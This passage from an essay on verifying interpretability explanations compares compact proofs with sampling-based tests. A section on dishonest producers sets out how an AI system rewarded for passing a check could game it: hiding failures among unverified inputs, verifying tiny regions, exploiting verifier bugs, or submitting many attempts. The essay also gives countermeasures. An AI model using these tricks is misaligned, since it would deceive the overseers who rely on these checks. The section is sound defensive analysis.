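The objection gets stronger if sampling only has to support the same accuracy bound as the proof. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 0.953. Testing 63 random lists without a mistake is enough to show, with a 5% risk of error, that a network is at least this accurate, and a network that is right 99.92% of the time will usually pass. At under 100,000 operations per run, the test takes at most 6.3 million operations, compared with 34 million for the proof. (With Gross and colleagues' higher estimate of the computation per run, the proof would take less computation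 than the test.) The proof removes the 5% risk, but for a claim about average accuracy, that rarely justifies a research project.

Sampling can miss rare failures. If n random runs show no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs. Current proofs don't rule out rare failures either, since an accuracy bound of 0.953 is compatible with a failure on 1 list in 22.

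However, the proof identifies the lists it couldn't verify, about 790,000 of them, so a checker could find the network's exact accuracy by running it on just those lists. Combining the proof with these runs would take less computation than brute force and would catch every failure. This doesn't work for lists of 20 numbers, where the average bound of 88.4% leaves more than 10³⁵ lists unverified.

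Another reply is that a sample supports claims only about the distribution it came from. An attacker won't choose inputs at random, and a deployed network may face different inputs. Testing the digit classifier on 510 images gave the wrong answer about which blocks matter across all inputs. A proof can establish a worst-case claim, which no random sample can do. But the claims proved for all inputs concern toy networks, and those about larger image networks cover only images almost identical to a few examples.

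Gross and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that a short proof measures how well someone understands a network. The mean+diff trick, which doubled one bound, supports this, as do the failed bounds that exposed gaps in the explanation of the group-operation networks.

This defence is the most convincing of the three, but the measure also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path, which bypasses the attention head, and bounded the error in two ways. One bound limited the overall size of the error, and the other limited how much the error could differ between possible answers, which decides the network's choice. Both used the same explanation and about the same number of operations, but the first guaranteed an average accuracy of about 0.000003 and the second guaranteed 0.633.

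Proof length also differs from simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes measuring simplicity by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the computation needed to check a bound. An explanation that takes one sentence to state can therefore have a very long proof.

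### What a dishonest producer could exploit

A producer rewarded for passing a check, such as an AI system trained to write explanations that score well, will tend to find the check's weaknesses, whether or not it means to deceive. Many of these weaknesses have already come up. The producer can submit an explanation that leaves causal scrubbing nothing to swap, run a hypothesis test on a small sample, or certify a score at a very low swap rate. It can also give ARC's estimator only the facts that favour its claim, or give the smoothing method of Anani and colleagues a search algorithm that always returns the same components.

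With a compact proof, the producer can't prove a false bound, but it can hide failures among the inputs that the proof leaves unverified. For example, it could make a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% fail on a chosen 1% of inputs. With a general neural network verifier, the producer can choose a tiny input region to verify or look for networks that trigger a bug in the verifier.

The checker can block several of these tricks by setting the policy, as in proof-carrying code. It chooses the behaviour, inputs, intervention distribution and sample size, and draws the random numbers only after the producer has submitted an explanation.

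Repeated attempts are harder to guard against. If a test accepts 5% of false explanations, a producer that tries 1,000 of them will get about 50 accepted. Correcting for this requires knowing the number of attempts, which an outside checker can't see. A sound verifier doesn't need the correction, because every bound it returns is valid. Soundness therefore matters more when producers are automated and can make many attempts quickly.

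People wrote the verifier for group operations and the argument behind it. If an AI system wrote them, the checker would have to examine the argument for subtle mistakes, which could take longer than the original interpretability work. If the argument were written in a formal language, a small, trusted program could examine it instead. The checker would still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what people want to know about the network.

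### The dispute over scaling

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a system comes with a proof that it meets a written safety requirement, given a mathematical model of the world. Gross and colleagues cite this proposal as a motivation for their work. They argue that verifying increasingly large models will require compact proofs, and that knowledge of a network's mechanism can be used to produce them.

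Gross and colleagues also supply some of the best evidence for the sceptics. They write that very few large software projects have ever been formally verified, and that none of those is comparable to a large transformer. Every verification project also takes a large fixed amount of work, however efficient the final check is. They consider it an open question whether their approach can work for larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself can work for those models.

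Necula similarly doubted that proving things about finished programs would work for ordinary software of realistic size. He suggested that the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine code, should construct the proof during translation. A supplier could also change the program to make the proof easier, for example by adding a check before a risky operation.

Both ideas have counterparts for neural networks. ARC wants to build explanations during training, and other researchers fine-tune networks to make their properties easier to prove. But a compiler starts from code that already follows its language's safety rules and only has to preserve that property, whereas training starts from random weights, so there is no earlier proof to carry over.

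Other researchers would judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *Evaluating Explanations* lists tests of this kind for the features that sparse autoencoders find, including whether the features help to remove knowledge from a model or to build more robust classifiers. Lee and colleagues describe a network that assessed knee X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts. Its performance improved significantly when experts corrected it. A checker can confirm such a result by measuring performance before and after. This works for large models and doesn't require a formal definition of the mechanism.

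Success at a practical task is weaker evidence about the explanation itself. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature that seemed to represent a chat model's refusal to answer. Researchers found it using chat-formatted text, but it did not generalize when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Someone who tested the feature only on chats could have found it useful and still been wrong about what it represented.
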